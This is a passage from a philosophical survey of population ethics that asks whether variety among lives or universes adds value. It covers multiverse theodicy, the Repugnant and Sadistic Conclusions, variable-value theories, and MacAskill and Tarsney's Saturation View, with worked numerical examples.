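- **Cost:** Creating one universe never uses up anything that God could have used for another.

The last assumption, unlimited resources, does the most to explain why Job's universe exists. A planner with the same view of copies but limited resources would start with the perfect universes. Even with resources for 10^100 universes, it would run out long before making every variation of the perfect one, so it would never create a universe with any evil. Its universes would all be blissful and nearly identical, with small differences such as cubic suns.

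A planner with limited resources would move on to worse universes sooner if it treated near copies as repeats, but each worse universe would still have to be better than the best alternative use of the same resources. The theodicy therefore gives people with limited resources no direct reason to make lives like Job's.

### A repugnant conclusion about universes

Li and Saad challenge the claim that adding a universe worth creating always makes the world better. They call this claim Universe Mere Addition and show that it leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion by the same reasoning as Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox.

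The argument begins with P, a world made up of a finite number of universes, each as good as a universe can be. The table has nine universes at level 100 and our own universe, U, at level 10.

| World | Universes and their values | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 at 100 | 900 | 100 |
| P+U | 9 at 100, 1 at 10 | 910 | 91 |
| Q | 10 at 92 | 920 | 92 |
| Q+U | 10 at 92, 1 at 10 | 930 | 84.5 |
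| R | 11 at 85 | 935 | 85 |
| ZU | 10,000 at 10.1 | 101,000 | 10.1 |

1. Our universe is worth creating, so by Universe Mere Addition, P+U is better than P.
2. Q has as many universes as P+U, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. So Q is better than P+U, and therefore better than P.
3. Adding our universe to Q gives Q+U, which is better than Q. Levelling the values again gives R, which is better still.
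4. Repeating these two steps leads to ZU, where every universe is only slightly better than ours. So ZU is better than P.

In Li and Saad's example, every universe in P might be full of flourishing people who never suffer, while the universes in ZU might have wars, genocides and famines as terrible as ours and differ from our universe mainly in that a reviewer unfairly rejects one fewer paper. They find it implausible that ZU is better than P, and conclude that Universe Mere Addition is false. Without that principle, the theodicy no longer explains why God would create every universe worth creating.

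They then argue that God would not create this complete multiverse, M. The proof uses two principles. The first, Invariant Worsening, is that if including certain universes makes one world worse, including them also makes any equally good or better world worse. Similarly, spoiled vegetables that ruin a mediocre pizza would also ruin a better one. The second, No Creative Worsening, is that God never includes universes whose removal would improve the world.

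If Universe Mere Addition fails somewhere in the series above, there is a world S, made entirely of universes worth creating, that gets worse when God adds further universes worth creating. Call the added universes *f*, and call the complete multiverse without them M−*f*. There are two cases:

1. If M−*f* is at least as good as S, then adding *f* makes it worse too. So M would be better without *f*.
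2. If S is better than M−*f*, then M−*f* contains extra universes whose removal would improve it by turning it into S. If M is worse than M−*f*, God would leave out *f*. If M is at least as good as M−*f*, removing the same extra universes would also improve M.

Either way, M contains universes that make it worse, so God would not create it. The proof assumes that these worlds can all be ranked against one another. If S were neither better than M−*f*, nor worse, nor equally good, neither case would apply.

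### Replies to Li and Saad

A defender could accept that ZU is better than P, much as Huemer accepts the original Repugnant Conclusion. Li and Saad regard this as a last resort. Some philosophers make the original conclusion easier to accept by arguing that lives barely worth living are much better than we imagine. The equivalent here would be to raise the standard for a universe worth creating until the universes in ZU fail to meet it. But our universe is slightly worse than those, so it would fail too, and the theodicy could no longer explain why God made it.

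Another reply is that one world is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for somebody who exists in both. Adding a universe full of new people would then make the world neither better nor worse. But creating any universe would also be no better than creating nothing, so no universe would be worth creating. God might still be free to create ours, but that explanation would work just as well if ours were the only universe.

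A defender could also reject Invariant Worsening, because the effect of an ingredient can depend on the others. Chocolate might ruin a pizza with tomato sauce but not a better one without it. In Pruss's example, a universe contains a thousand philosophers who care about little except whether other universes exist, and who have good reason to believe that none do. If their being right is just enough to make their universe worth creating, it is worth creating alone but not as part of a multiverse, where they would be wrong.

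Li and Saad object that what people in our universe ought to do would then depend on universes they can never affect. They also consider three ways in which the value of a universe might depend on the others:

- **Equality:** Adding a great universe might make an equal world worse by introducing inequality. But the series never adds a better universe to an equal world, and M is itself extremely unequal.
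- **Preferences:** Beings in a good world might strongly want a worse universe to exist. Li and Saad think it is perverse to create suffering people just to satisfy others. If it were acceptable, God's own preference for our universe could justify it without a multiverse.
- **Infinite value:** If the world is already infinitely good, a finite loss might not make it worse. But then a finite gain would not make it better, and God would have no reason to add our universe. By the same reasoning, genocide would make an infinitely good world no worse than peace.

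A repetition discount, which none of these suggestions involves, can block the levelling step from P+U to Q. It is compatible with Universe Mere Addition as long as it leaves every good universe with some positive value. If the ten universes in Q were near copies and each counted half as much as the one before, they would be worth just under 184 in total, while the universes in P+U would be worth 910 if none resembled another. Li and Saad could respond by making the universes in each world equally varied. Their argument would then work if there were enough different kinds of universe only slightly better than ours.

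The last option they consider is that God created a smaller multiverse that includes our universe. If the value of a world is the average value of its universes, adding ours improves the world only if the others are worse on average, which makes the problem of evil harder to solve. If each additional universe adds less value and the total approaches a limit, the defender has to explain why the world was not already close to that limit before God added ours. If only universes above a critical level improve the world, either ours is below that level and not worth adding, or it is above that level along with everything in ZU, and the repugnant conclusion follows again.

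### Deceptive universes

Pittard accepts that a God who can create many universes would have lower standards for each one, but he thinks this gives believers reason to distrust their own beliefs. A universe can be good on balance even if its inhabitants are badly mistaken about it. For example, God could create a universe in exactly the state ours was in five years ago. Its inhabitants would remember childhoods that never happened, but their lives from then on could be as good as ours. Other universes might look like ours until midnight, when the laws of physics change and everything falls apart.

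There are many more ways for someone with your experiences to be wrong about the universe than to be right. Pittard admits that he can't show this by counting, because there may be infinitely many universes of each kind. He compares the problem to guessing about an alien object that is either furry and red, or not furry and blue, green or yellow. There may be infinitely many possible objects of each kind, but without further evidence the second description seems more likely because it allows more variety. If God creates universes without favouring those that match their inhabitants' experiences, a believer should similarly suspect that she lives in a deceptive one.

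God could always increase the total value of a multiverse with mostly honest universes by adding a larger number of good but deceptive ones, so it doesn't help to say that a mostly honest multiverse would be better. It is also unclear whether deception wrongs anyone. Pittard imagines Jill, who learns after death that her universe was only five years old. She could not have lived in an older universe, because the person there would have been somebody else. If her life was worth living, she arguably has reason to be grateful.

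God might even have a reason to deceive people. They could develop courage and compassion in response to suffering that only seemed to happen, if God switched off their consciousness at the worst moments and gave them false memories. In "Answer to Job", Job asks whether the people with the worst lives could be bodies without consciousness. God refuses to say whether he did this, but admits that it would make charity towards them a lie and would make him a deceiver.

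A more promising reply, according to Pittard, is that God wants true friendship with creatures and so has reason to exclude deceptive universes, even very valuable ones. This reply requires giving up the rule that God creates every universe with more good than evil. A critic could then ask why God's friendship with creatures would rule out deceiving them but allow them to suffer for no purpose.

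## Variety in total, average and variable-value theories

A repetition discount determines how much credit each life receives, but an objective also needs a rule for combining the credits. That rule affects how many lives an optimizer creates and how good the worst of them are.

### Discounted totals and discounted averages

Suppose there are types of life at welfare levels 10, 9, 8 and so on, and each additional life of the same type counts half as much as the one before. A discounted total adds up these discounted values, and a discounted average divides that total by the number of lives.

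| Lives | Credits | Discounted total | Discounted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 10 | 10, 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 10, 9 | 10, 9 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 17.5 | 5.83 |
| 10, 10, 9 | 10, 5, 9 | 24 | 8 |
| 10, 9, 8 | 10, 9, 8 | 27 | 9 |

If the population has to contain exactly three lives, both objectives rank the three different lives first and the three copies last. The two objectives always agree when the population size is fixed, because dividing every total by the same number can't change the ranking.

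The discounted total and the discounted average lead to different populations when the optimizer can choose the population size. Any life that earns positive credit raises the discounted total, so an optimizer maximizing it goes on to add lives at levels 7, 6 and 5, and with enough resources it reaches level 1, as in the ten-type model. The discounted average is highest for a single life at level 10. The first life of the best type earns a credit of 10 and every other life earns less, so any other population has a lower average.

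Without the discount, the average view ranks one life at level 10 and a billion copies of it equally. The discount breaks this tie in favour of the smallest possible population.

This result assumes the optimizer starts with an empty world. If ten copies of the best life already exist, their average credit is only about 2.0. Adding one life of a new type at level 3 raises the discounted average to about 2.1, although ordinary average welfare falls from 10 to 9.4. A discounted average can therefore also reward adding worse lives once a population consists of a single type.

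One possible fix is to divide by the sum of the discount weights instead of the number of lives, but this removes the reward for variety. Two copies at level 10 would score 15 ÷ 1.5, which is 10, while lives at levels 10 and 9 would score 9.5, so the monoculture would again be the best outcome.

The average view allows an ideal world to have only one inhabitant, which few people would accept. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, uses Parfit's example of Adam and Eve, who both live at level 100 and could create a hundred people at level 99 without making themselves worse off. The average view implies that they should not, because the average would fall to about 99.02. Discounting repeated lives doesn't avoid this result, since the average falls even if all 102 lives are completely different.

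### Hurka and Ng

The average view gives implausible results for small populations, and the total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion for large ones. Variable-value theories behave like the total view when there are few people and more like the average view when there are many. Their supporters hoped one of them might be Parfit's Theory X, an axiology that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without implying anything equally hard to accept.

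The philosopher Thomas Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea that an increase in population has more value when the population is small. Sider explains that Hurka compares people to endangered species. We make great efforts to save the last members of a species simply because there are so few, and perhaps additional people also matter more when there are few people.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a formula for a theory of this kind. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, state it in a general form:

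Value = *f*(N) × Q

N is the number of people, Q is their average welfare, and *f* is a function that never decreases as N grows. If *f*(N) = N, the formula gives the total view, and if *f* is constant, it gives the average view. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if *f* has an upper limit.

For example, let *f*(N) = 1,000N ÷ (N + 1,000), which is close to N for small populations and never reaches 1,000. A hundred people at level 100 then score about 9,091, compared with 10,000 on the total view. A population at level 9 always scores below 9,000, however large it is, so it can't outrank the original hundred. A population at level 10 can, but it needs 10,001 people, compared with 1,001 on the total view.

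The formula doesn't depend on whether lives are alike. Two worlds with the same number of people have the same *f*(N), so the one with the higher average welfare ranks higher. Three identical gardeners at level 99 therefore outrank a sailor, a mathematician and a gardener who average 98. In a crowded world, a completely new kind of life also adds as little value as another copy of an existing one with the same welfare.

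The main objection to Hurka's theory and Ng's formula is that they can imply that adding a good life makes the world worse. With the function above, adding a life raises the score only if its welfare is greater than Q × N ÷ (N + 1,000). In a population of ten, the new life has to be only about 1% as good as the average, but in a population of 9,000 it has to be more than 90% as good. If those 9,000 people are all at level 100, adding a person at level 89 lowers the score.

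Adding several good lives can then be worse than adding one bad life, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. If 9,000 people are at level 100, the score is 90,000. Adding one person at −10 lowers it to 89,990, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to about 89,960.

Bossert and colleagues show that changing the function does not solve this problem. They study a broad class of theories, including Ng's formula and critical-level views, and prove that any theory in the class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it meets one condition. The condition is roughly that inequality within an existing group matters less as more people join at a single welfare level, until it hardly matters.

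Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, argue that these theories also lead to the kind of judgement that made the Repugnant Conclusion troubling. They imagine a future with trillions of people, most of them much better off than we are. Surely the life of a happy professor in a rich country today doesn't make that history worse. Suppose the professor's welfare level is 10 and ten trillion other people average 100. With the function above, a new life would have to be almost exactly as good as the average to add value, so the professor's life would count as a loss.

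To avoid this, the function has to stay close to the total view up to much larger populations. Replacing 1,000 with 90 trillion in both places is just enough to stop the professor's life from lowering the score. But then ten trillion people at level 1 score 9 trillion, more than ten billion people at level 890. Spears and Stefánsson give an argument that covers any function that rises by no more with each additional person than with the one before. It shows that, in the same situation, ten trillion lives at a low positive level still outrank ten billion lives about ten times as good.

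Ng's formula still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it, because it ranks some populations of excellent lives above every population of lives barely worth living. But someone who objects to the total view's preference for huge populations of poor lives would probably also object to the rankings described above. A supporter could instead accept that the professor makes a splendid future worse, but few people would find that attractive.

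A discounted total does not face the same dilemma, because the professor's life always earns some positive credit, however well other people live.

Ng (1989) argues in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* that no theory can meet all of Parfit's requirements. The number-dampened theory, which Ng calls Theory X′, violates the principle that adding good lives never makes a world worse, but meets the other requirements. Ng recommends the total view instead for impartial comparisons because he finds the case for the Repugnant Conclusion compelling.

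### Sider's geometrism

The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed a variable-value theory that always counts an additional good life as an improvement. He calls it geometrism. It ranks the people with lives at or above zero from best off to worst off and gives less weight to each successive person:

Value = *u*₁ + *u*₂ ÷ *r* + *u*₃ ÷ *r*² + …

Here *u*₁ is the highest welfare level, *u*₂ is the next highest, and *r* is a number greater than 1. People with welfare below zero have a separate sum that starts with the worst off.

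With *r* = 2, people at levels 10, 8 and 4 score 10 + 4 + 1, or 15. Adding someone at level 6 moves the person at level 4 from third position to fourth, and the score becomes 10 + 4 + 1.5 + 0.5, or 16. Adding any life above zero raises the total, because each existing position is then held by someone at least as well off as before, and the new last position adds a positive amount.

The theory also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because the weights have a finite sum. Sider thinks *r* should be close to 1. If *r* is 1.01, the weights never add up to more than 101, so a population with everyone at level 63 can't score above 6,363, however large it is. A hundred people at level 100 score more, about 6,366.

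The main objection to geometrism is that it favours the best off. With *r* = 2, welfare levels of 10 and 1 score 10.5, while levels of 6 and 6 score only 9, although the second pair has more total welfare and no inequality. With *r* = 1.01, neighbouring positions get nearly equal weight, but in a large population the best-off person's welfare still counts more than 20,000 times as much as that of the thousandth best-off person. Spears and Stefánsson point out that geometrism ranks any equal population of at least two people with good lives below some unequal population of the same size with a lower average.

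Sider presented geometrism to show that a compromise between the total and average views need not imply that adding good lives can make a world worse, but he does not endorse it. Its weights depend on how well off people are rather than how similar they are, so it does not discount repetition. A sailor and a gardener at the same level of welfare receive the same weights as two identical gardeners at that level.

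### The ancient Egyptians

Suppose someone could create a hermit who would have a good life and never affect anybody else. Sider takes this case from the philosopher James Hudson, who used it against average and variable-value theories. On the average view, creating the hermit is wrong if very many ancient Egyptians had better lives than the hermit would, but right if they lived badly enough to bring the average below the hermit's level. It seems absurd that deciding whether to create the hermit should require research into Egyptian history.

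This complaint is about the lack of separability. Forethought defines an axiology as separable if adding the same separate group of people to two populations never changes which is better. The earlier example of Euclid shows that the average view is not separable. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, classify variable-value theories as also not separable, and total and critical-level views as separable.

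With the function used above for Ng's formula, the number of Egyptians can affect whether a new life improves the world, even if they don't change the average. Suppose a thousand other people have an average level of 20. Creating a hermit at level 12 improves the world, because the new life only has to be above level 10. If there were also 8,000 Egyptians at level 20, the new life would have to be above level 18, so creating the hermit would make the world worse.

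Geometrism avoids the problem for one hermit but not for two, as Sider acknowledges. Suppose two hermits could live at levels 8 and 6 or at levels 10 and 1. With *r* = 2, each level counts half as much as the next higher one, so if nobody else exists, the first pair scores 11 and the second 10.5. If one ancient Egyptian lived at level 7, the scores become 13 and 13.75, so the second pair is now better.

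Repetition discounts are not separable either. Suppose a planner can create a gardener at welfare level 99 or a sailor at level 97, and a copy of an earlier life counts for half. The gardener is the better choice unless an identical gardener lived in ancient Egypt. In that case a second one adds only 49.5, and the sailor is better.

Writing for Forethought, MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has to accept this, because variety consists in lives differing from one another. He also thinks his theory violates separability in a less troubling way than Ng's does. On Ng's formula, a group's contribution nearly always depends on the size and welfare of every other group. With the function used above, a thousand people at level 10 score 5,000 on their own, but two such groups score about 6,667 together, even if they have nothing in common. Under a repetition discount, the values of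 two groups add up if nobody in one resembles anybody in the other.

MacAskill also imagines that perfect replicas of an Egyptian society have already existed trillions of times. He finds it natural to take this into account before making another, and to think that a new form of life would be more valuable.

This reply works best for a very gentle discount, under which a single Egyptian gardener makes almost no difference. With a halving discount, one identical life thousands of years ago would reverse the planner's decision. The objection also keeps some force in the extreme case, since the new Egyptians would enjoy their lives just as much whether or not the replicas had existed.

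### Value holism

The Egyptian objection assumes that each life should contribute the same value whatever else exists. In *Value Holism* (2011), Richard Yetter Chappell rejects this assumption, which he calls value atomism. On his alternative, value holism, a part's contribution depends on its relation to the whole. For example, laughter is good in itself but can make a funeral worse.

Chappell first applies this to a single life. A 25-year-old can either live to 75 or take a gamble with a 50% chance of living to 125 and a 50% chance of dying immediately. The expected number of further years is 50 either way. Chappell thinks the 25-year-old should refuse the gamble, because the later years may add less to the life as a whole, even if each is just as pleasant. By then, the person may already have achieved most of what they wanted.

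He then considers two holistic ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. One is to reject the claim that adding good lives never makes a world worse, because a world of flourishing lives may be better without mediocre ones, just as mediocre paintings can spoil a collection of masterpieces. The other relies on what he calls the diversity principle: "Multiple evaluands count for less the less distinct they are." An evaluand is anything we evaluate, such as a life.

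To support the second approach, Chappell compares two versions of the vast population Z. In one, the same life of muzak and potatoes is repeated. In the other, which he calls Z*, each life contains only modest value but offers something distinctive. He thinks the first version seems repugnant partly because repeating the same life doesn't appear to add much value. Z* seems less repugnant to him, and he leaves open whether a smaller population of flourishing people would be better than Z*.

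A discount that counts each further copy of a life half as much as the one before gives this result. A thousand different lives at level 10 score 10,000. A million copies of one life at level 1 score less than 2, but 20,000 different lives at level 1 score 20,000. The discount therefore ranks the repetitive version of Z below the thousand lives at level 10 and the varied version above them.

Valuing variety can also interrupt the Mere Addition Paradox, because, as Chappell notes, making everyone equally well off may be a loss if it reduces diversity. However, levelling people's welfare need not make their lives alike. If the lives remain equally varied at each step, the argument still leads to a huge population of varied lives barely worth living. Chappell can accept that outcome because he does not think it is very repugnant, but valuing variety does little to answer someone who objects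 to the low quality of the lives.

He tests the diversity principle with a digital person about to split into a hundred running programs. Ninety-five will have the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. The person can improve either the shared future or the five unique ones. If each improvement is worth 1 point per program, a simple sum gives 95 points for the first option and 5 for the second. With a halving discount, the first option adds just under 2 points and the second still adds 5, so the second is better. Anyone who would choose to improve the five unique futures is strongly committed to the diversity principle.

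Chappell finds it hard to get clear intuitions about such cases. He suggests that the proportions might matter even if the absolute number of copies does not. The person could then care most about the future that 95% of the programs share, without caring whether there were a hundred programs or a thousand.

One objection to holism is that a world can't be worse unless it is worse for somebody. Chappell argues that supporters of the total view can't use this objection. They think it would be a mistake not to create population Z if we could, even though nobody would suffer from that choice, since the people in Z would never exist. They therefore already accept reasons that don't come from anyone's complaint, and Chappell thinks this allows for holistic reasons too.

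The argument is effective when the choice is about who will exist, but less effective against Thornley's example, where increasing variety makes Ana worse off and she exists and can complain. A supporter of the total view can accept impersonal reasons to create happy people and still deny that variety justifies making someone less happy.

Another objection is that holism is too flexible. Once the value of a life can depend on everything else, a philosopher can adjust the theory to fit almost any intuition. Chappell replies that ethics properly works by adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together, but he grants that atomism is simpler.

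### Heteric welfarism and Copied Colonies

Livermore develops a more specific theory, heteric welfarism (from the Greek word for "different"), in which diversity matters alongside the quantity of welfare and how equally people share it. The relevant diversity is in conscious experience, so different landscapes or genes have value only through the experiences they make possible.

His main argument uses the Copied Colonies case, in which a society can send genetically identical populations to many stars or genetically different ones to fewer stars. Sending different populations has obvious practical advantages. A disease or an unexpected problem might destroy every identical colony, and colonists who knew about their near copies might find their own projects less meaningful.

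Livermore rules out these reasons by stipulating that the identical plan produces more colonies even after allowing for such risks, that the colonists don't mind having near copies, and that total welfare is higher. The colonies also stay very similar over time, although their inhabitants have as much freedom as we do. Anyone who still prefers the different colonies has some reason to think diversity matters in itself.

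The preference is easier to share in this example than in Homogeneity, because each colony has a million people who can have varied friendships and communities. But it is hard to imagine a million free people building the same society over and over for many generations. Some readers may prefer the different colonies because they expect the identical plan to require hidden control, or to fail in a way that Livermore has ruled out.

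Livermore compares the value of diversity to the value of population size. Someone who thinks more good lives are better wants value to be more extensive, and a wider range of good experiences extends it in another way. Livermore finds views that favor more extensive value more affirming than views on which only the quality of lives matters.

Heteric welfarism conflicts with the Pareto principle, because it can rank a rare life at level 9 above a common one at level 10 even if the same person would live either and nobody else is affected. Livermore compares this to the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, that making the best off worse off can reduce inequality without helping anyone. He suggests keeping a modified Pareto principle, on which a benefit that harms nobody makes the world better if diversity stays the same.

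The theory also gives a reason to save an endangered animal species if its members experience the world in an unusual way, but no such reason to save a plant that feels nothing and does not affect anyone else's experiences. It can even favour creating new forms of experience through synthetic biology or artificial intelligence, although Livermore stresses that the risks might outweigh the benefits.

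### Small, Big, Boring and Wild worlds

Livermore suspects that people resist the Repugnant Conclusion partly because they dislike sameness. The philosopher David Heyd, for example, asked what good there could be in a world "swarming" with people whose lives are barely worth living. The word suggests insects without individuality, but the Repugnant Conclusion does not require the people to be alike.

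Livermore separates the two concerns by imagining five worlds. He doesn't give a formula, so the table uses an invented objective that adds total welfare to a bonus of 100 points for each kind of life.

| World | People | Welfare level | Kinds of life | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small World | 100,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 12 million |
| Big World | 11 million | 1 | 20,000 | 13 million |
| Big Boring World | 13 million | 1 | 2,000 | 13.2 million |
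| Small Wild World | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 10.1 million |
| Larger Wild World | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 20.2 million |

Big World has the same variety as Small World, but its people have more setbacks and fewer happy moments. It scores higher because it has so many people. Big Boring World lacks variety but makes up for it with an even larger population.

Small Wild World can't outrank Small World in this example, even though everyone in it lives a different kind of life, because a hundred thousand people can't live more than a hundred thousand kinds of life. Livermore has this limit in mind when he doubts that a small population could be diverse enough. Doubling the population raises this limit enough for Larger Wild World to outrank Small World, although its people have only 2% as much welfare in total.

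The ranking depends heavily on the form of the diversity term. With a halving repetition discount and no bonus, a life at level 1 adds at most 1 point, however unusual it is. If Small World has five instances of each kind of life, it scores 3.875 million, and a world of completely different lives at level 1 would need more than 3.875 million people to outrank it. Variety can still justify replacing excellent lives with barely good ones, but only if the barely good lives are vastly more numerous.

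Livermore thinks it is not obvious that preferring Big World to Small World is repugnant, since its inhabitants are just as much individuals. He expects some people to find a preference for Small Wild World repugnant, and says that intuitions may differ about Larger Wild World. He concludes that valuing diversity may avoid every repugnant result for some people, while others will still object to any theory that spreads value so thinly.

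He also warns that intuitions about extremely diverse worlds may be as unreliable as intuitions about extremely large ones. His examples still help readers test what bothers them about Z. Someone who objects to Big World as strongly as to a world of muzak and potatoes is objecting to low welfare, and valuing diversity will not remove that objection.

### Lifesaving Medicine and equal respect

A theory that values rare experiences can also conflict with equal respect. In Livermore's Lifesaving Medicine case, described earlier, diversity counts in favour of saving the small group with the rare culture.

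Livermore considers whether people would agree to such a policy before knowing which group they would belong to. They might agree to help the poor, because anyone could turn out to be poor. But it is unclear why anyone would want compensation for having rare experiences, since people with rare experiences could be rich and powerful. If isolation or discrimination made them worse off, that would be a reason to help them without any appeal to diversity.

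People might also want to live in a diverse society because it would be more interesting or offer more choices. Livermore replies that this would make diversity a source of welfare, not something valuable in addition to welfare. He concludes that the insurance argument does not justify favouring the small group.

The conflict is worse when the numbers are unequal. If lives in the large group count for 20% less because they are similar, saving twelve of them counts as saving 9.6, so under the theory it would be better to save ten people from the small group. Using diversity only to break ties would avoid this, but it would also mean choosing the identical plan in Copied Colonies, because that plan has higher total welfare.

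In his other case, which involves fertility treatment, Livermore is more willing to let diversity influence who receives it. This is partly because asking what people would agree to in advance gives much less guidance when the decision determines who will exist.

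## The Saturation View

Livermore argues that variety matters but gives no formula for trading it against welfare. The Saturation View, which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, provides one. Forethought published MacAskill's draft on 24 April 2026. An earlier version discounted lives by their similarity to others, but MacAskill found what he considered serious problems with it. In his replies for Forethought in May 2026, he wrote that he and Tarsney were still working on a more polished academic paper.

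### The formula

The view scores a world in four steps, taking either whole lives or single experiences as its units.

1. Every possible type has a place in a space, with similar types close together. Welfare is not part of a type, so the same kind of gardener occupies the same point at level 9 and at level 10.
2. Each good life adds intensity at its own point in proportion to its welfare. It adds less at nearby points, and none beyond a certain distance.
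3. A saturation function converts the total intensity at each point into illumination. Illumination rises with intensity, but more and more slowly, and never reaches a fixed ceiling.
4. The value of the world is the illumination added up over the whole space. Bad lives go through the same steps separately, and their total counts against the world.

MacAskill compares the space to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each new life sends current to the lights above its own hue and the neighbouring hues. Near-identical lives light almost the same region, so an optimizer gains almost nothing from trivial variations.

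In symbols, the value of a world *w* is

V(*w*) = ∫ C(*s*) φ(I⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ C(*s*) φ(I⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*)

and the positive intensity at a point *s* is

I⁺(*s*) = Σ *f*(*u*ᵢ) × κ(*d*(*t*ᵢ, *s*) ÷ R(*u*ᵢ)), summed over every life *i* with welfare above zero.

- *t*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the type and welfare level of life *i*.
- *d*(*t*ᵢ, *s*) is the distance between that life's type and the point *s*.
- R(*u*ᵢ) is the life's reach, the distance at which its contribution ends. Reach can grow with welfare, up to a limit.
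- κ is the falloff function, which is 1 at distance zero, never increases with distance, and is 0 from the edge of the reach outwards.
- *f* converts welfare into intensity. By default *f*(*u*) = *u*, but a function that flattens out would give priority to the worse off.
- I⁻(*s*) is the matching sum for lives below zero, using the size of their negative welfare.
- φ is the saturation function, which starts at 0 and approaches 1.
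- C(*s*) is the cap density, which sets how much value a fully lit point can contribute.
- μ is a measure, which gives each region of the space a size.

The caps add up to a finite amount over the whole space, so no world's value can exceed a certain limit. The view also requires that the value of copies of a single type, however many there are, always fall short of that limit by at least some minimum amount.

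### A model with nine types

Forethought illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid in which each cell represents one type of life. A life of an outer type splits its welfare equally among its own cell and all neighbouring cells, including diagonal ones. A life in a corner cell thus spreads its welfare over four cells, and a life in the middle of a side spreads it over six. The central type covers lives with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, which contribute only to the central cell. Lives of the outer types have welfare at least 0.01 above or below zero.

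The saturation function is φ(*x*) = *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), so an intensity of 1 makes a cell half bright and an intensity of 3 makes it three-quarters bright. In one of Forethought's examples, two lives at levels 3 and 5 share a corner type, a life at level 6 has the side type next to that corner, and a life at −4 has another corner type. The first two lives add 2 to each of four cells. The life at level 6 adds 1 to each of six cells, including those four. Four cells then have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, for a total illumination of 4. The life at −4 subtracts half a point in each of four cells, so the world scores 2.

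The next table applies the same rules to four other worlds.

| World | Total welfare | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight lives of one side type at level 10 | 80 | 5.58 |
| One life of each outer type at level 9 | 72 | 7.90 |
| One life of each outer type at level 2 | 16 | 5.59 |
| A million lives of the central type at level 0.009 | 9,000 | 0.9999 |

A monoculture of a side type stays below 6 however many copies it contains, because its lives don't light the far row of cells. A monoculture of a corner type stays below 4. A varied world can approach 9, and a world of barely positive lives stays below 1. The saturation function is so steep that eight different lives at level 2 narrowly outscore eight copies of a life at level 10.

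Two types on opposite sides are enough to light all nine cells, so the model needs far less variety than the full theory would. MacAskill thinks any one type should light only a tiny part of the space, and that a realistic grid would have at least trillions of trillions of cells.

### The Mere Addition Paradox in the nine-cell model

Parfit's paradox alternates two moves: adding people whose lives are worth living, then making everyone equally well off while raising the average. Forethought's example starts with 10^49 lives of each outer type at level 10, a population that scores just under 9. A planner then makes all of these lives slightly better and adds 10^100 lives at level 0.001. The score rises, so the Saturation View accepts the addition.

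The levelling move then fails because nobody can equalize welfare without changing people's types. Lives of the outer types always have welfare of at least 0.01, and lives of the central type always have less. If everyone's welfare is barely above zero, everyone has the central type, and the score is below 1.

In this model, adding a good life always raises the score and adding a bad one always lowers it. The view therefore also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, unlike Ng's formula.

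MacAskill thinks the paradox seemed compelling because people overlooked variety. He keeps a restricted form of the levelling principle: if two outcomes contain the same people with the same types, the one with the higher average and less inequality is better. According to the draft, the nine-cell model satisfies this principle, but there are counterexamples.

Suppose a million people have one side type and are at level 1, while one person has the opposite side type and is at level 10. The score is about 7.87. Bringing everyone to level 1.0001 raises the average and removes the inequality, but the score falls to about 6.43. The million had already filled the cells they can reach, so their gains add almost nothing, while the other person's loss empties three cells.

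In this model, levelling is safe only among people of the same type. The view still blocks the route to the Repugnant Conclusion, but it rejects more of the ordinary case for equality than MacAskill's diagnosis suggests.

### Low-welfare confinement

This escape depends on an assumption that Forethought calls low-welfare confinement. For some small threshold ε, the upper limit on the value of worlds where every life has welfare between 0 and ε must be lower than the limit for worlds where every life has welfare above ε. In the nine-cell model these limits are 1 and 9. The assumption allows for infinitely many barely good types, as long as the region they can light has limited value.

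One reader of MacAskill's replies for Forethought noted that the Repugnant Conclusion returns if every type allows low welfare. In the nine-cell model, enough lives at welfare level 0.001 in every outer type would then raise the score above that of any particular excellent world. So the view needs a rule about which types can exist at which welfare levels, even though welfare is not part of a type.

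MacAskill's first defence is that the space of types is part of the moral theory and does not have to match any independent facts about similarity. Theorists can shape it to fit their considered judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. His second defence is that a future containing nothing truly wonderful seems very far from the best possible future, however many barely good things it contains.

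His second defence, which uses an ordinary notion of similarity, is that barely positive levels cover only a tiny part of the range of positive welfare, so lives or experiences at those levels probably include only a small part of the possible variety. This argument is weak if welfare is not part of a type. A narrow band of welfare levels could then contain as many types as a wide one, just as a narrow price range can contain as many kinds of goods as a wide one. His claim that experiences such as creative insight can't be barely good is more helpful, because it concerns the types themselves.

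Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's summary, called confinement "philosophical wishful thinking". He thinks it is a substantive claim about reality that MacAskill added without justification to get the result he wants. Cosmos Institute objects more broadly that a theorist who draws the map and sets the distances to match their own intuitions will always get the answers they wanted.

These criticisms are fair if MacAskill is trying to persuade someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, since that person can draw a different map. They matter less if he is trying to show that there is a consistent theory on which variety is valuable, adding good lives is good, and the Repugnant Conclusion is false. One example is enough to show that, even if it was designed for the purpose.

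Even with confinement, the view accepts many trades that resemble the Repugnant Conclusion. Another reader of the replies suggested that 10^20 distinct lives barely worth living could outrank 10^7 extremely good ones. With the gentle discount that MacAskill prefers, this is probably right. Suppose each type can contribute up to 10^36 points, roughly in line with his example of a type that takes trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to reach half its maximum. Ten billion varied lives at level 100 are worth about 10^12 points. Slightly more than 10^14 identical lives at level 0.01 would be worth more, because neither population is close to the maximum for any type.

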